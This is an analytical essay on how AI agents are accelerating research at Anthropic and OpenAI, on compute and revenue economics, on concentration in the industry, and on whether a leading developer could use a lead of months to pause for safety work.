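Once agents do all the research, a developer with 2 or 10 times its rival's compute has 2 or 10 times the research input, whatever σ is. If a developer's chance of making the next advance is proportional to its research input, one with twice its rival's compute wins a race to five advances 70% of the time with human staff (at σ = 1) and 86% of the time with agents.

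Agents are still far from doing all the research. Anthropic divides the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rates how much of it Claude does. According to Globaia, a site that charts trends in AI, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, but had fully automated none of it. People still choose what to work on and how to divide up the compute. In the model behind *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research tasks are complements, so the few that only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest.

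### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

The best measurement comes from METR's study inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

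METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure is more accurate if Anthropic was partly catching up, but too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models to the benchmarks. METR's best estimate is about twice the earlier rate for tasks with clear goals, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it.

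METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. Outsiders largely can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

nostalgebraist raises a plausible rival explanation, that Anthropic's acceleration is the same one-time change OpenAI went through a year earlier. OpenAI's rate of improvement also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning training, and nobody credited coding agents for that. The public scores can't rule this explanation out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump when Anthropic built its first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well.

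Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises the objection that matters most for the role of capital. If agents let researchers test ideas several times faster, the company should buy more compute to run the tests. Tadepalli uses a production function that weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, compute gets 45% of the credit. On that assumption, 44 points of METR's 80% would come from AI itself and 36 from extra experiment compute. METR's finding about *training* compute doesn't rule this out.

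The split depends on Anthropic being able to buy more compute at a steady price. By Tadepalli's figures, AI could get the full 80% if each doubling of compute raised the cost of the next unit about 2.5-fold. Even so, agents that produce more ideas do make experiment compute more valuable.

### How much more do researchers get done?

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers a case where compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency tenfold. If only the methods that raise efficiency speed up, they must improve 2.6 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes a factor of two to three.

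Labour is only half of what produces better methods in Cotra's model, so without extra experiment compute, making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of the labour needed to about tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. If experiment compute had grown in step with labour, as Tadepalli thinks it should have, a two- to threefold rise in each would have been enough at the start.

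Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was then seeing. Ryan Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He expects that speeding up researchers fortyfold would much more than double progress. With the weights Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, a speedup of a little under sixfold would be enough to double it. Anthropic's figure makes sense only if experiment compute is a severe bottleneck.

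Direct measures of researchers' output are crude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the increase still implies more than a twofold uplift if the new code is as good as the old, though others at METR disagree.

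Developers' spending on agents is easier to track. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A chart that Willison reproduced shows the median researcher's daily use rising from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, nearly half of a junior research scientist's pay, and two more doublings would take it well past that pay. But these figures measure costs rather than results, and researchers can easily use agents unproductively.

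### What OpenAI's loss record adds

Faster research should produce better base models, among other things. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 base models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. They left out an unreleased model that continues the fall.

Agents probably didn't start this acceleration. OpenAI's researchers hardly used them in February, and models released that spring came from earlier work. gw's explanation, that OpenAI was making up for two years of neglected pretraining, fits the dates better. Agents could still have helped with the later models.

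The size of the break is also in doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is partly an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The capabilities index doesn't have a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Models with similar loss have differed in capability before. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the index.

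### Can researchers substitute for compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for frontier AI research. They used data on developers' compute and wages. In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is about zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data were poor, but the choice of model matters more than the data.

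Whether compute has become cheaper or more expensive depends on whether we assume that research needs experiments at the scale of the largest training runs. Chips give about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so a unit of computing has become cheaper relative to researchers. Compute's share of research spending has also grown, as happens when a cheaper input replaces a more expensive one. But the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year, so an experiment at that scale costs about 3.4 times as much as it did the year before. If research needs such experiments, compute has become more expensive and developers have still spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when they can't replace an input.

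The answer depends on how much developers can learn from small experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways around a compute shortage: making better predictions from small tests, making each experiment cheaper, and favouring approaches that need fewer experiments. METR saw no clear compute bottleneck at Anthropic over the next year, but its view changed several times during the study. Anthropic may also avoid a bottleneck by buying more chips.

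*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, training and running the agents as separate possible bottlenecks. All three use the same chips, which also serve paying customers. Adding agents may also bring diminishing returns. Bogaart and colleagues summarise an argument by Philip Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, that researchers can divide and recombine their work only so far. If twice as many agents did only 1.41 times as much work, a developer with twice its rival's compute would have 1.68 times the research input, instead of twice as much.

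Most of this debate is about how fast AI could improve itself, but a compute bottleneck would also affect who leads. A severe bottleneck would slow everyone down and make compute more decisive, because agents would be plentiful and experiments would be the only scarce input. Suppose a developer has half its rival's compute, and so can run half as many agents and half as many experiments. At σ = 1, it would match its rival if its agents were four times as productive as its rival's. If σ is 0.5 or less, no improvement in its agents would be enough.

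### What would still help followers

Better methods spread, and faster progress shortens the time needed to catch up. If agents doubled the pace of progress, effective compute would grow 1,600-fold a year instead of 40-fold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute that learned each new method as it appeared would then trail by less than four months, down from seven and a half.

If the leader kept its methods secret, and each doubling of research effort doubled the efficiency of a developer's methods, the leader would eventually have methods ten times as efficient as well as ten times the chips, a hundredfold gap in effective compute. The lag would again be seven and a half months, but each month would bring twice as much progress as before. The assumption about research effort is shaky because past estimates come from years when compute was also growing quickly, so compute may have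 produced some of the gains attributed to research effort.

Followers can also rent agents from the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic took in about $1.67 for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. At that markup, a rival renting Claude would get about 60% as many agents for its money as Anthropic does. The true figure varies by product, but the rented agents would be as good as the ones Anthropic sells to anyone else. The Rundown AI points out that the follower would still have to build workflows, pay for repeated runs and supervise the agents. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the inference compute being monitored.

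### The models developers keep to themselves

Renting doesn't help if the best agents aren't for sale, and developers do have models they don't sell. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes testing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

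The few public clues suggest that unreleased models are weeks ahead of the ones on sale. Two unreleased models on METR's chart of Anthropic's scores share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay equates to about three weeks of progress. Willison guesses that OpenAI's staff got GPT-6 Astra in late July, about six weeks before its release, because their use of agents rose steeply then. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including internal models raises the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Public scores therefore probably miss some of the recent progress.

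A lead of a few weeks matters much more if each improvement in the agents speeds up the next, because a developer that starts slightly ahead could then pull away from rivals using last month's model. If agents gave research a single boost, the gap would stay about the same. METR's published data are consistent with both possibilities. Delaying a model's release for longer would increase the leader's advantage, but it would also reduce the sales that help pay for compute. Google, which earns most of its money elsewhere, could afford that more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic.

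## Will the AI industry concentrate around its best-funded developers?

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute with money from customers and investors, who give more to developers with good models. At the end of 2025, the developers ranked in nearly the same order by compute as by score. That could be because more compute produced better models, but it could as easily be because better models brought in more money for compute.

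*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute makes better AI. If every link is strong, a small early lead should grow until one or two developers dominate.

### Did Anthropic's money or its models come first?

Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The table compares its later compute spending with its revenue. Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, reports the 2025 figures from a draft of Anthropic's share-sale filing that Reuters saw. The 2026 revenue comes from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and the 2026 compute spending comes from the research firm Sacra. The 2024 row and the first two quarters of 2026 are calculated from the totals and growth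 rates in those reports.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $6.40 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.60 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

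Investors paid for most of Anthropic's compute in 2024 and a large part of it in 2025. Since the start of 2026, customer revenue has more than covered it. The loop that You and Bye describe has therefore supported Anthropic for less than a year.

Anthropic first took the lead well before that, when Claude 3 Opus ranked first on Epoch's index in early 2024. The company's sales were then running at about $87 million a year, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That was too little to pay for the model, so the money came from investors. Amazon and Google had agreed the previous autumn to invest up to $6 billion between them. Capital came before the lead, but investors committed it because they believed in a team whose models had never led.

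Anthropic's revenue surge began after it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. Annualised revenue (recent sales extended over a full year) was $9 billion at the end of December, $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion by late May. You and Bye suggest that coding agents had passed a threshold of usefulness. Opus 4.5 scored three points below Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's index, though, and OpenAI held first place from 11 December until June. Customers paid for a model that was good at their particular work, while the index measures broader ability.

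Anthropic took first place with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after its revenue surged but before it had most of the compute that the surge paid for. Its compute spending rose only about 15% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then 64% in the second quarter and 78% in the third. Fable 5 came out before the second quarter ended, so Anthropic must have done much of the work on capacity it had arranged earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record in November, is the first of its leading models that could have used the extra compute throughout development.

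Lenders also backed Anthropic early. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue took off. In the largest deal, a company set up only for this purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

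Lenders charge 5.75% on the main protected part of that debt and 8.5% on the part Broadcom doesn't cover. On the $24 billion borrowed at the lower rate, the difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise accounts for only some of this, because the protected lenders are also repaid first. Google similarly supports about $15 billion of loans for the buildings. A developer that seems likely to succeed can therefore borrow on the credit of richer companies that want to sell to it, so its funding is partly a result of its expected success.

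Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 followed the same order. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) shows that on 17 November, eight days after releasing Fable 5.2, the company planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised between $58 billion and $64 billion. Two days later the sale raised $81 billion, enough to pay for about two years of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending.

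Developers whose money came from something other than their AI models can help separate the two directions of cause. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft earned theirs from advertising, retail, software and cloud computing, so a lead in AI can't explain their wealth. Google is the only one of the four that has ever held first place on Epoch's index, which it did for 39 days. Four companies make a small sample, and their existing businesses may have held back their AI work in other ways. But the comparison suggests that much of the link between money and leading comes from good models attracting money, and that less of it comes from money buying good models than the rankings imply.

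### OpenAI spends more and has stopped growing, for now

OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises. Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with $11.5 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Bloomberg figures that Park cites. These figures overstate the gap because when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

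OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter, to roughly $10 billion. If its compute cost about $14 billion, as its annual plan implies, it spent $1.40 on compute for each dollar of revenue, compared with Anthropic's 58 cents. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter at $13.5 billion. Anthropic's operating losses from the beginning of 2024 to September 2026 total $12.3 billion.

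At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and a fifth below its target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributes the stagnation partly to customers' poor reception of the new model. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra is about level with Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch's index, and Anthropic's revenue surged during a period when it trailed on that index. The best score and the most revenue are therefore less closely linked than the loop requires.

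Two months of flat annualised revenue are weak evidence of a lasting problem. The measure is informal, and OpenAI says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. The plateau also won't force OpenAI to cut its compute soon. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has about $130 billion, enough for nearly three more years at that rate. But investors are already more cautious, and OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target.

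Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had chosen to buy less compute. In a December 2025 interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes the effects of that choice in spring 2026, when Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and OpenAI offered to double its own limits. OpenAI was also telling investors that it had far more compute than Anthropic. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that Anthropic would probably suffer for underestimating demand.

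In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. The compute shortage raised Anthropic's costs and annoyed its customers, but the company still took first place on Epoch's index during the shortage.

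### From 20% to 80% in five years

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership is a poor guide to who builds the best models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute. Together they used 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025.

A May 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI asks what would happen if the top two developers kept growing faster than everyone else. It starts them at a 20% share and supposes that their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

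share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in the fifth year. The last column below shows how much of each year's new compute the two developers would have to acquire if nobody retired old chips.

| Year | World compute (start = 1) | Top two developers | Their share | Their part of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | |
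| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 27 | 12.8 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 81 | 51.2 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 243 | 204.8 | 84% | 95% |

By the fifth year the two developers would be taking almost every new AI chip in the world, and in the sixth they would need more chips than exist. The growth rates therefore can't last, and Epoch offers the calculation only as a naive illustration. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. The two developers' share after five years would be 43% if they grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, or 63% if they started at 15%.

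Money is the most obvious limit. The industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, close to 1% of the world's output. Once the top developers use most of the compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch calculates that fourfold annual growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. The five hyperscalers have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch expected it to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

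Prices are a second limit. The hourly cost of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buyers who want a larger share of a fixed supply have to outbid others, including Google and Meta, which own their chips and can keep them.

Revenue growth would also have to continue. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Nolan adds that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

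Long contracts push the other way, because they reserve future supply for the developers that sign them. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That total equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic said in the draft filing from September that, of the $518 billion it then owed six partners, about 80% either could not be canceled or had to be paid whether or not it used the compute. These contracts make Anthropic hard to displace if demand keeps growing, but they could bankrupt it if demand falls short, and the industry would then concentrate around the remaining developers.

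### How earlier forecasts have done

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra made the general argument for concentration in a 2023 paper and again in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Training a model is expensive, but the developer pays for it once and can then sell the model to many customers for many uses, so the largest developer can spread its costs most thinly. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

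Behind the frontier, a dozen developers now publish open weights. At the frontier, two developers are about level and others are within months. The frontier has room for fewer developers partly because serving customers costs much more than it does for ordinary software. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on the compute that served its customers. Suppose a developer keeps 40 cents of each dollar after those costs and spends $20 billion a year on research. It needs $50 billion of revenue to break even, so a $200 billion market has room for four such developers. A larger market would have room for more unless research spending grew with it, which John Sutton's theory of sunk costs predicts.

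*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which has 20% of the world's AI compute in 2027 and leads its rivals by three to nine months. In one of the two endings, the US government makes the five largest trailing companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share to 50%. The five must therefore have held at least 30% between them, so OpenBrain had at most about three times as much as the average among them. The lag formula turns a threefold gap into a lead of about four to five months, so the scenario's assumptions about capital and the lead are consistent.

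The scenario's 20% share looks realistic. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year while the world total tripled each year, its share would reach 18–27% by the end of 2027. The assumption of a single clear leader has held up less well. In December 2025, Anthropic and SpaceXAI trailed OpenAI by amounts within the scenario's range, but Google was closer and Meta was much further behind. Anthropic has since caught up with OpenAI in scores and narrowed the gap in spending. The scenario also doesn't show that markets concentrate by themselves, because the jump from 20% to 50% comes from a government order.

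Forecasters who looked beyond capital better predicted who would lead. Around the start of 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five developers on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of research. Google had the best average rank, at 2.0, and Anthropic was second at 2.6, despite ranking last on both data and compute. FutureSearch still picked Anthropic to lead at the end of 2026 because talent and research automation seemed to matter more. Those two factors would have to count at least 1.75 times as much as the others for Anthropic to rank ahead of Google.

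With less than a month to go, FutureSearch's pick of Anthropic looks good, although GPT-6.2 Astra is close behind. The compute ranking behind the forecast was poor, since it put SpaceXAI second and OpenAI fourth, while Epoch later estimated that OpenAI had the most compute of the five developers and SpaceXAI the least. Anthropic also didn't take the lead from last place in compute, because its compute spending tripled between the first and third quarters of the year. The forecast is good evidence that talent and useful coding tools predicted the leader, but weaker evidence that a developer can lead without much compute.

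*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a LessWrong post, claimed that only Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta both had enough compute to train frontier models and were trying to build human-level AI. It put the cost of a frontier training system at $5–7 billion in 2024, $7–11 billion in 2025 and $35–45 billion in 2026, and called the barrier "increasingly insurmountable" for companies without impressive achievements in AI. It considered only Google and OpenAI sure to overcome that barrier in 2026.

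This forecast has been right about compute so far, as Epoch's five largest users of compute at the end of 2025 were the same five companies. It was wrong about models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher on Epoch's index in August 2026 than anything from Google, SpaceXAI or Meta, though Moonshot never had a training system of that kind. The writer also expected financing to be a serious obstacle for Anthropic and xAI, but lenders then financed Anthropic's data centres based on revenue it had not yet earned.

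Early in 2026, Epoch AI forecast revenue without making any assumption about capital. It extended Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth and OpenAI's 3.4-fold growth and found that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's in the middle of the year. In its newsletter, Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast, since growth that fast usually slows. Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter, almost exactly when projected, helped by the difference in how the two companies count sales.

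### Concentration without a stable leader

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The five developers' shares of their combined compute at the end of 2025 were about 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%, which gives an index of about 2,220.

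That number says less than it seems to. Five firms of equal size would score 2,000, so most of the index comes from the choice to count only five. The result changes a great deal with what one counts:

| Shares of | Firms counted | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The five developers' combined compute, December 2025 | The five developers | 2,220 |
| All AI compute in operation, December 2025 | The five developers | 325 |
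| AI chips owned, December 2025 | The five hyperscalers | At least 1,150 |
| Revenue from generative AI, August 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | 1,460 |
| All AI compute after five years of Epoch's illustration | The top two developers | 3,550 |

Each row except the first leaves out the remaining firms, so the full index would be somewhat higher. The second row uses Epoch's estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. The revenue row uses annualised sales of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, in a market that You and Bye put at almost $200 billion. They found no other independent model developer with sales of $1 billion or more. Revenue is already concentrated among developers, but the use of compute is not.

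None of these figures shows who has the best model or how long that developer will keep the lead. First place on Epoch's index passed between OpenAI and Anthropic three times from June to November 2026, while both companies' compute grew quickly. If Epoch's illustration came true and the top two ended up with 42% each, the industry would be far more concentrated than it is now, but neither would have a compute advantage over the other. If each had an even chance of leading each year, the chance that the same one led for five years in a row would be 1 in 16.

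To hold a more stable lead, a developer would need to keep its customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers do stay, because businesses build a model into their own systems, and that these switching costs outlast benchmark leads, which have a half-life of six to twelve months. This could protect Anthropic's income after a rival passes it on quality, as customers' habits protected Intel's. But Anthropic warned in its draft filing that many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts and could cut their spending, and two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Forlini reports that within two weeks of its release in late November, Google's Neon model was already taking market share on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between developers' models.

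## Can a leading developer use its head start to buy time for safety?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has stayed ahead for long since June 2026. Several plans for making AI safer nevertheless assume that a developer with a lead of months could stop before a dangerous step, study the risks and start again before anyone overtook it.

### Who would hold the lead, and what they would do with it

The simplest plan is for the leading developer to slow down as its models become dangerous and use its lead for safety work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a version of this plan. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model currently counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the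 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under these conditions, Anthropic would delay development until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risks, but only while it believed it had a significant lead.

A second plan doesn't require the developer to be first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore set out to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The developer still needs enough capital to stay near the front, since rivals have little reason to copy a company whose models are far behind.

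In the third plan, a country or a group of allies holds the lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei argued that democracies should deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and use the time this gains to build AI more carefully. Common rules would restrain companies within the democracies.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also favours tight control of chips, but mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI lab. They think a large national lead is itself dangerous, because a state close to dominating others through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage its data centres. They argue that this threat should deter every state from seeking such dominance.

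### How much caution can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the choice a leader faces. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

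Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. At *µ* = 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest only by dropping every precaution while the strongest takes them all.

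If the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest wins, and

leader's safety = lead in capability / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. To see why, suppose the leader is 0.25 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and the leader picks a safety level of 0.5. The second team could win only by dropping to 0.25, which would give it a 25% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets half the value of a 50% chance, which is also 25%, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. Had the leader been any more careful, the second team would have undercut it.

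If full precautions take six months, this leader is six weeks ahead and can spend three months on precautions without losing its lead. Its precautions can take longer than six weeks because its rival doesn't mind losing enough to drop all of its own. Between fully hostile teams (*e* = 1), a leader six weeks ahead can spend only six weeks on them.

The model's formulas give the chance of disaster in each case. The table uses *µ* = 1.

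| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity raise the risk here. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know their own strength. Without that knowledge, a team has no special reason to gamble, but one that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks.

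Armstrong and colleagues summarise this as danger increasing the more teams know, but the table shows a more mixed pattern. Most of the extra risk comes from teams learning their own strength. Learning their rivals' strength as well makes no difference between fully hostile teams and makes less hostile ones safer. But this knowledge does more harm when ability matters more. At *µ* = 2, the risk between two hostile teams rises from 33% to 42% when they can see each other's capabilities. Capability indices and published loss curves show AI developers roughly where everyone stands, but the model doesn't give one answer on whether that is dangerous.

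The model also assumes that there is only one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In frontier AI, the second and third developers also release their models, so a careful leader doesn't remove the danger from a careless follower. The model assigns capability to teams at random, so it can't show what happens when one of them buys more compute. Its most useful result for the pause strategy is that the leader's caution falls in proportion as its lead shrinks.

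### Spending a three-month lead

Suppose a developer is three months ahead and pauses for two. It should have a month left when it resumes. If it misjudged its nearest rival by six weeks, the result looks quite different:

| Nearest rival's true position | Lead before the pause | Lead after a two-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 3.0 months | 1.0 month |
| Six weeks further back | 4.4 months | 2.4 months |
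| Six weeks closer | 1.6 months | 12 days behind |

It is easy to misjudge a developer's lead by six weeks. The uncertainty on a single score in Epoch's index is about twice that, and developers use their best models privately before they sell them. If OpenAI's staff had GPT-6 Astra about six weeks before its release, as Willison guesses, that would account for an error of this size.

Pausing is much riskier with several close rivals, because the leader has to be right about all of them. Suppose every rival appears to be three months behind, and the estimates of their positions have independent errors with a standard deviation of six weeks. If the developer paused for two months, its chance of losing the lead would be 23% with one rival, 55% with three and 74% with five. To be 90% sure of staying ahead, it could pause for about five weeks against one rival but only two weeks against three.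 Independent errors are a pessimistic assumption, since a mistake in reading public scores would probably affect the estimates for all the rivals at once.

Three months is also a generous starting point. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in August 2026 was worth about three weeks.

A pause in research may set the leader back by less than the length of the pause, because its new chips keep arriving. If compute grows fourfold a year and better methods add another factor of ten a year, compute accounts for about 38% of progress, so halting only the research on methods for two months would set the leader back by about five weeks. That assumes it could put the new chips to work as soon as it resumed. Followers that copy the leader's methods or train on its outputs would also slow down.

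Anthropic has already tried a more limited version, delaying a model's release while continuing development. Restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview kept attackers from using its hacking skills. But OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 in the same month, so defenders got much less time than the five months Z.ai took to gain the same ability.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the best test of the second plan because it has publicly explained its reasons and has had to choose between them. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough.

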